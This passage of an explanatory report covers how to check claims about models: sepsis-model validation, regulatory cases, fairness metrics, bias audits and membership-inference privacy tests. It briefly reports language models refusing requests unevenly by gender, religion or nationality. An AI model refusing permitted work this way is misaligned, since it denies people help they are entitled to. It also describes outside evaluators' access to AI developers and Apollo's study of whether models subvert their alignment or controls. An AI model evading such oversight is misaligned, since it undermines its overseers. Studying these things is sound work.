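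Differences in measurement explain more of the gap. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, instead of at any time during the stay, the AUC rose to 0.76. Epic had also identified sepsis cases differently, using billing codes. Its figure may well have been correct for the time window and definition of sepsis it used, but a hospital that read only the figure would not have known what those were.

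Later studies found that the model's AUC also depends on the hospital and on when the scores are produced. Lyons and colleagues (2023) reported AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again studied Michigan patients, using about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score during a stay and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5 when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model's inputs include the tests and drugs that doctors order when they suspect an infection, so its predictions probably reflected what the doctors already suspected.

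Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. This should help with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a different model. Neither Epic's figures nor a good result at another hospital would then be enough to establish how well the local version works.

### Models that anyone can download

Claims should be easier to check when the model and the test data are both public. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes et al., 2022) compared 36 image models across four sites that distribute them. Among the ten largest discrepancies, the same model's accuracy differed between sites by 1.23% to 2.62%, and its running time by 9% to 131%. Some models with the same name had different architectures. The accuracy gaps are small, but they could matter to a buyer choosing between two models that are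 one percentage point apart in accuracy.

A fresh test set makes a bigger difference. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for a standard image test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one, so the published scores showed fairly well which model was best, but they overstated how often it would be right on new photographs.

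### Claims that regulators challenged

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against IntelliVision Technologies, which sells face recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC pointed to tests by NIST, a US government standards agency, in which the software was not among the 100 best and its error rates varied with sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said the training images showed only about 100,000 people. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires it to support such claims with competent testing.

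The attorney general of Texas settled a similar case in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed either to explain how it defines and calculates any such figures it advertises or to have an independent auditor assess them.

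A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 summaries would contain no severe errors 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, and someone would have to compare each summary with the patient's record.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were false. The FTC had the easier task, because NIST had already tested IntelliVision's software alongside its competitors'. Nobody had comparable results for Pieces, and the dispute depended on what the company meant by "severe".

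### METR's check of a risk report

Outsiders cannot test some of the most important claims by the largest developers, such as how much a company's unreleased models help its own researchers. In the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of 2.

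METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

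METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticised the public report for understating the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models covered posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with that indicator, because the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, but it was misleading because it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had raised a related objection to an earlier report, from February 2026, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before AI could do all of the research.

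METR could check the August claim only because Anthropic opened its records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could mistake the recent progress for a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

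METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate includes improvement from every cause, so it isn't quite the same measure as the factor in the August report. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

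Readers cannot check the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, but the company could give the same reason for withholding embarrassing evidence, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference.

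### Assessors inside the companies

METR did other checks of Anthropic's claims that autumn, under quite different terms. In September, METR (2026) contributed a summary to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report.

| Check | What the evaluators had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
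|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days of query access | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment section (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Acceleration (METR) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

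All three are outside checks, but they deserve different amounts of trust. If a company can veto a review, outsiders won't know about the unfavourable ones it blocked, so a favourable review is weaker evidence than it looks. If the company can only redact, and the evaluator can report the redactions, readers at least learn that something is missing.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that evaluators could examine this material on the public's behalf. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives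 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

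Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. The second limit seems serious, because nobody else can test those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce will tell the public which access requests OpenAI declined.

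Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee could not easily report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

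Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It has already used this right to say that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), which also reports a warning from Nightingale researchers that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. Because these limits are public, readers will know that a report of no subversion is weak evidence.

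### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every report of a test include this kind of context, either in a separate document or in a section of a model card. They say testers should justify their methods, state their assumptions, admit the limits of their results and report on six features. The table applies these features to METR's acceleration assessment.

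| Feature | What readers should learn | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | Specialist nonprofit; one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic |
| Scope | What the test covers, and when the result expires | Speed of model improvement at Anthropic, as of October 2026 |
| Method | Procedure and how to interpret the scores | Benchmark trends, internal data, interviews |
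| Access and resources | Type of access, time, computing power, funding | Eleven weeks with internal records; no hands-on use of unreleased models |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Review | Who checked the work, how to get errors corrected | A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work |

Readers of this assessment also need to know what the company could remove from the text, and METR states this at the top of its report.

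Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 points for full information on a feature, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. Scope averaged 1.25 and method 1.15, but access averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. Only seven reports gave any information about access, and only three gave any about how the testers were chosen or paid. The reports included some by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the omissions were not confined to companies describing their own models.

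Like a model card, an audit card can be complete but wrong. The scores measure only how thoroughly testers report. A report gets full marks for review even if nobody reviewed it, provided the testers say so and justify it.

### Cards written by language models

Language models could make cards more accurate if they make fewer mistakes than a hurried employee when copying facts from a developer's files. When a card generated by Toma and colleagues contained errors, typically only one section was inaccurate. Most errors were speculation or citations that did not support the text. A simpler tool, which only rearranged existing cards under standard headings, lost about 4.5% of the information in a typical card and put content in the wrong place in 1.9% of sections.

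But Toma and colleagues used the developers' own cards as the ground truth. If Epic's documentation had been the source, a perfect generator would have reproduced the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the study would have counted it as correct. Generated cards can also only be as good as their sources. The 48 models came from the thousand most popular on Hugging Face and already had cards of at least 1,000 words. The generator depended heavily on the models' research papers, and models without a card probably often lack a paper too.

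Writing model cards automatically may reduce copying errors, but it cannot correct a false claim, and repeating the claim in tidy form could make it look better supported. To check their tools, Toma and colleagues had a language model break each card into separate statements, typically 69 of them, and people needed to correct very little. Automation might be more useful to auditors, who could use such a list to decide which claims to test.

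### What an outside check still takes on trust

An outside check comes from someone who did not build the model and has less to gain from a good score. It can also bring in evidence the developer would not have published, as METR did with the 1.97 figure. But the checker may still depend on the developer. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

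METR had to trust that the records Anthropic supplied were accurate and that the company hadn't withheld others that would have changed the result. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's estimate describes October 2026, so a reader in 2027 would have to assume that the pace had not changed.

Wong and colleagues had to take much less on trust, because their hospital held both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. The city will eventually hold similar records for its loans, but only for the applicants it accepted, so it will never learn whether the applicant with a score of 0.38 would have repaid.

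## What fairness tools can and cannot establish

The missing repayment records also limit what the city can learn about fairness. Most fairness tools compare a few rates across groups, and some of those rates depend on outcomes that nobody has observed.

### The rates and why they conflict

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that a model selects for something such as a loan, an interview or an investigation. Calculating it requires only the model's decisions and each person's group. Researchers call equal selection rates across groups statistical parity.

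Other measures compare the decisions with what happened. For the loan fund, a refusal can count as a prediction that the applicant would default. The false positive rate (FPR) is then the share of good payers the fund refuses, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters it accepts. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

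Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. These shares are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters refused | 40 | 16 |
| Good payers refused | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
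| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

The model's results are the same for both groups on two of these measures. In each group, 80% of refusals are correct and the model misses 20% of defaulters. But the fund refuses good payers in group A four times as often as those in the other group.

This conflict follows from arithmetic. If p is a group's base rate, the model correctly refuses a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct refusal it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is one for every four when PPV is 0.8. Dividing the wrong refusals by the share of good payers, 1 − p, gives

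FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When base rates differ, two groups cannot have the same precision and the same error rates unless the model never refuses a good payer. The fund could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% to match group A's by refusing 12 more good payers, but group B's precision would fall to 50%. Popoola and Sheppard cite 2017 papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues for general theorems of this kind.

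A claim that a model passed a fairness test therefore means little unless it names the measure. Applicants who would repay a loan have most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a loan officer deciding how far to trust a refusal would care about precision. The city cannot calculate the false positive rate from its own records. To estimate it, the fund would have to lend to a random sample of applicants the model would refuse.

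### The four-fifths rule

Selection rates are easier to obtain, and auditors of hiring tools often judge them by a threshold from US employment law. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

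The four-fifths rule was never the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a low ratio can still defend a selection procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The rule now has weak official standing. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the law's rules on disparate impact (neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group) without finding a constitutional conflict. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines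 and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop the rule. Title VII still imposes liability for disparate impact, and the National Law Review notes that the EEOC's plan left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines.

Software can apply the four-fifths rule's 0.8 threshold to anything with a selection rate. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) uses the term "off-label" for measures that AI governance tools apply outside their intended setting, and warns that such tools can create a false sense of confidence. A program that turns the four-fifths rule into a pass mark leaves out the question of whether the selection procedure is justified. A lender could pass by refusing applicants at random, as long as it refused the same share of each group.

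The result also depends on which outcome the program counts. Suppose a fraud model flags 4% of one group and 10% of another for investigation. The second group is flagged two and a half times as often. But if the program counts the people who aren't flagged, the rates are 96% and 90%, and the ratio is 0.94, which looks close to equal.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. If ten men and ten women each have a 50% chance of selection, the lower selection rate falls below four-fifths of the higher one 56% of the time. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 41% give a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths threshold, although chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 900 people. Ferrara proposes statistical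 tests that account for group size and show when a group is too small to support any conclusion.

### Combinations of groups

A model can also pass for every attribute separately and treat people very differently by combination. Suppose equal numbers of people apply from each of these four subgroups:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group 1 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
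| Ethnic group 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both ethnic groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for both sex and ethnicity, but 0.43 (30/70) between subgroups that combine the two. The discrimination case against General Motors that Mitchell and colleagues cite had a similar structure.

Testing every combination of characteristics soon produces small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 subgroups. The loan vendor's 10,000 test applications would average 125 people per subgroup, with far fewer in the rarest. The city could ask for results on the combinations it has most reason to worry about, and the number of people in each.

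### When sex has a SHAP value of zero

A vendor might answer concerns about sex discrimination with marginal SHAP charts in which sex always scores zero. Any model that never receives sex as an input will get this score. The charts would be correct, but they would not show that the model treats men and women equally, because it might rely on a proxy, a feature closely associated with sex.

Suppose a model does not receive applicants' sex, refuses everyone who has had a career break of more than a year, and approves everyone else. If 40% of women and 5% of men have had such a break, the model approves 60% of women and 95% of men, an impact ratio of 0.63. Sex would still score zero on every feature-importance chart. Changing only the recorded sex on 200 applications and comparing the scores would not detect the disparity either, because the model's inputs would stay the same.

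Equal approval rates would not show that the model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group and are both approved, though the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about cause and effect. This seems true for career breaks too. Whether the feature is an unfair stand-in for sex or a legitimate sign of difficulty in repaying depends partly on why breaks and defaults are correlated, which SHAP does not measure.

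Attributions can still help the city decide what to test. An applicant's SHAP values add up to their score minus a baseline. If women and men have the same baseline, the difference between their average scores therefore equals the sum of the differences in their average SHAP values. If women score 0.07 lower on average, the charts might attribute −0.09 of this to career breaks, −0.02 to income and +0.04 to missed payments. The city could then ask the vendor to train a version without career breaks and report how approval rates and accuracy change. The evidence about the proxy would come from this second model rather than the charts, because another explanation method might divide the 0.07 differently.

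Ferrara describes a more systematic use of attributions, the Equal Treatment Inspector, which is a second model that predicts each person's protected attribute from their SHAP values alone. If it does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. The method can reveal differences that cancel out, for instance if women lose 0.05 on average through career breaks but gain 0.05 through fewer missed payments.

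The inspector's standard is very strict because Ferrara defines equal treatment as no dependence on group membership, direct or indirect. If men earn more than women and the model uses income, the SHAP values for income will help the inspector predict sex. A lender could reasonably defend using income, so a positive result would justify investigating the model but would not settle whether it is unfair.

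### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested a model more thoroughly than most buyers could, but the results still did not predict how it would behave in use. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Journalists obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and reported on them in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, including assets and previous benefits. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which is easier to interpret than most models.

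The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (selection rate) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with sound applications (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
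| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth shows one against Dutch applicants. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but achieving it would not give people with sound applications an equal risk of being flagged. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were sound. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants with sound applications and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

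On the city's measure, the first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and did the reverse for the other cases. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data.

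The city reported in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In mid-2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

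Lighthouse Reports can explain the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, so the model's threshold was probably too low. Raising it could have fixed the excess. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% or more would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 25% of the men, such a gap would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

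The bias tests had also used past applications, and the developers had adjusted the model until it did well on them. They had tested only the groups they thought of. The city had not checked parents, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants and that reweighting had widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women.

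The identity above rules out full equality on every measure when base rates differ. It does not support Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

Amsterdam's procedure arguably worked, since the pilot exposed the problem and the city stopped. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city then went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. The documentation was less successful, because the register entry now lists the model as "out of use" but still includes equal treatment among the advantages and omits the pilot's results.

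### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit of each tool every year and to publish a summary. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

For tools that score candidates, the audit reports how many people in each group score above the median, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

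Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide discretion to decide that a tool falls outside the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible. If each ratio has a 4% chance of being low and an audit reports 20 independent ratios, 56% of audits will contain at least one low ratio. The same audits can therefore look reassuring when a reader counts ratios and worrying when the reader counts audits.

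Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the highest rate for any group was 50%, giving a ratio of 0.9. If another 30 applicants of unknown race were all Black, and the tool selected anywhere from none to all of them, the true rate would lie between 45/130 and 75/130, and the ratio between 0.69 and 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

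Some audits contained hardly any evidence about the employer's own decisions. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and use test data when real data are too scarce. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one, so its passes are weak evidence that a tool is fair.

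Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state Comptroller's review of the city agency in charge. The agency had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The Comptroller also made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from it in general.

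### Fairness tests of generative models

A generative model's output depends partly on how the tester phrases the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested the size of this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They used four kinds of prompt to ask it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, then counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords. For each kind of prompt, the table shows the highest rate among the four groups, based on 200 texts per group.

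| Kind of prompt | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| Summarise a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would flag the model with the first three kinds of prompt and clear it with the fourth. The difference between 4% and 6.5% is only 8 texts against 13 and could easily be chance, but the difference between 4% and 23% could not easily be. Repeating the same prompts with new random seeds also changed the highest rate from 9.4% to 12.5%. Settings that made text generation more random raised that rate slightly.

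Vladimirova and colleagues describe these results as opposite fairness verdicts on one model, but the table reports how often the model used stereotypes, not how differently it treated the groups. With story prompts, the stereotype rate exceeded 5% for all four groups, and over the whole experiment the groups' results were nearly identical. A story also gives a model more room for stereotypes than a memo does. The experiment is strong evidence that a rate measured with one kind of prompt does not hold for another, but weaker evidence that the choice of prompt creates or removes a gap between groups.

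Refusals can cause unequal treatment as well. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy in which language models' safety measures refused requests at different rates depending on the gender, religion or nationality involved. Many audits discard refusals as missing data, which would hide this. (Qwen hardly ever refused in their own experiment.)

Some researchers have proposed that developers publish a Fairness Card with any fairness claim about a generative model. The card would list the prompts, groups, settings, number of samples, scoring method and treatment of refusals. They concede that a developer could still pick prompts that make its model look fair, and that the cards do not directly address unfair decisions about jobs, credit or services.

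Such decisions are the city's main concern with the language model that reads applicants' letters. When the city compares pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's religion, it should match the style of real applications and settle the wording of the request before seeing any results. It should run each pair several times, because a single reversed recommendation might be due to the random seed. It also needs to count the cases in which the model declines to make a recommendation.

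## What privacy tests can and cannot establish

The vendor built its loan model from thousands of people's financial records, and the city may ask whether anyone could get those records back out. If the vendor later retrains the model on the fund's own applicants, even the fact that someone's record is in the training data would be sensitive, because it would show that the person had asked for a hardship loan. The vendor could offer any of three assurances, and each needs its own test:

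| Claim | What could refute it | What a passed test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains no personal data | Extracting a record, or telling who was in the training data | Attacks that nobody tried |
| The synthetic data are anonymous | The same attacks on the synthetic records, aimed at unusual people | Other data from the same generator |
| Training was differentially private | An error in the proof or code, or an attack that beats the promised limit | Whether the limit is strict enough |

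### Membership inference as a measurement

Membership inference uses a model's outputs to test whether a person's record was in the training data. It works because many models fit their training records slightly better than other records. The tester collects training records (members) and similar records from outside the training data (outsiders). An attack gives each record a score, such as the model's confidence in the known outcome, and labels every record above a cut-off a member. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of outsiders that it labels as members.

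Accuracy is a poor summary of an attack's result. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders identifies 10 members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. It will typically be right about 505 members and 500 outsiders. The vendor could truthfully report an accuracy of 50.25%, barely better than chance, although the attack has exposed ten people. Another attack could reach the same accuracy by doing very slightly better than a coin toss on every record, without being reliable about anyone.

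In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. A common attack that uses only the model's error on each record identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. The AUC can mislead in the same way as accuracy. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack that failed at low false positive rates and had a competitive AUC only because the model happened to be unsure about the outsiders in that comparison.

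A positive result can be weak evidence about a particular person even when the false positive rate is low. If 1,000 of a city's 100,000 adults are in the training data, an attack that flags 1% of members and 0.1% of outsiders will flag 10 members and 99 outsiders. Some kinds of people are also much more likely to be flagged by mistake. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found groups of records whose false positive rate was up to several thousand times the overall rate. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examined how a model owner could rebut the claim that they had used a particular image. The researchers could produce an equivalent model to rebut the claim for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs.

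These results would help a vendor in court, but they don't show that its model is private. An employer who wanted to avoid hiring people with money troubles might act on much weaker evidence than a court would accept.

### Tests that find too little or too much

A vendor can get a reassuring result by using a weak attack. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences whose developers had tested them with membership inference. The earlier tests, which used weak attacks and did not measure leakage for the most vulnerable records, understated the leakage by a factor of about ten.

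Other tests may give false evidence of leakage because the members and outsiders differ in ways unrelated to the model. Suppose the vendor's training data come from 2023 and the tester's outsiders applied in 2026, when incomes were higher. Classifying everyone with a high income as an outsider might be right 60% of the time without using the model. An attack on the model that was also right 60% of the time would then not be evidence of a leak.

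*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that attacks that never see the model scored above the expected AUC of 0.5 on datasets that researchers use to test large models. Often the members were web pages from before a certain date and the non-members were pages from after it. Matching the two sets on average does not fully solve this problem, because unusual records may still be easy to tell apart, and a test at a low false positive rate depends on those records.

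Researchers still use some of these datasets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the difference in dates but keeps the data because there are few alternatives for OpenAI's closed models, whose training data are not public. For open models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a cleaner comparison in *CheckMIABench*. They take a copy of the model saved partway through training and treat text used before that point as members and text used afterwards as non-members. Both come from the same collection, so they should not differ systematically.

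More simply, the loan vendor could set aside 1,000 applications at random before training and use them as the outsiders. The city should also ask how well an attack does without the model, which takes almost no effort to check.

### What differential privacy promises

An attack test covers only the attacks that someone ran. Differential privacy instead limits every possible attack by limiting how much one person's data can affect the result. *Information Flows for Athletes' Health and Performance Data* (2024) gives the standard definition. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

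P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

For a trained model, M is the whole training procedure and the outcome is the model it produces. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The other parameter, δ (delta), allows for a small chance that the main limit fails.

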